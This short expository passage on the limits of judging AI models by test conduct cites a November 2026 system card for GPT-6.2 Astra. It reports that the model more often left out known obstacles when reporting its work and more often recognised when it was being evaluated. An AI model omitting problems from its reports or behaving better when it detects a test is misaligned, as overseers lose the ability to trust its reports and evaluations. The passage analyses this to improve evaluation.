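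Judging a model by its conduct in tests also has a weakness, because the model may behave better when it detects a test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra, in November 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, acknowledges that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. Good results in obvious tests are therefore weaker evidence than logs from ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.
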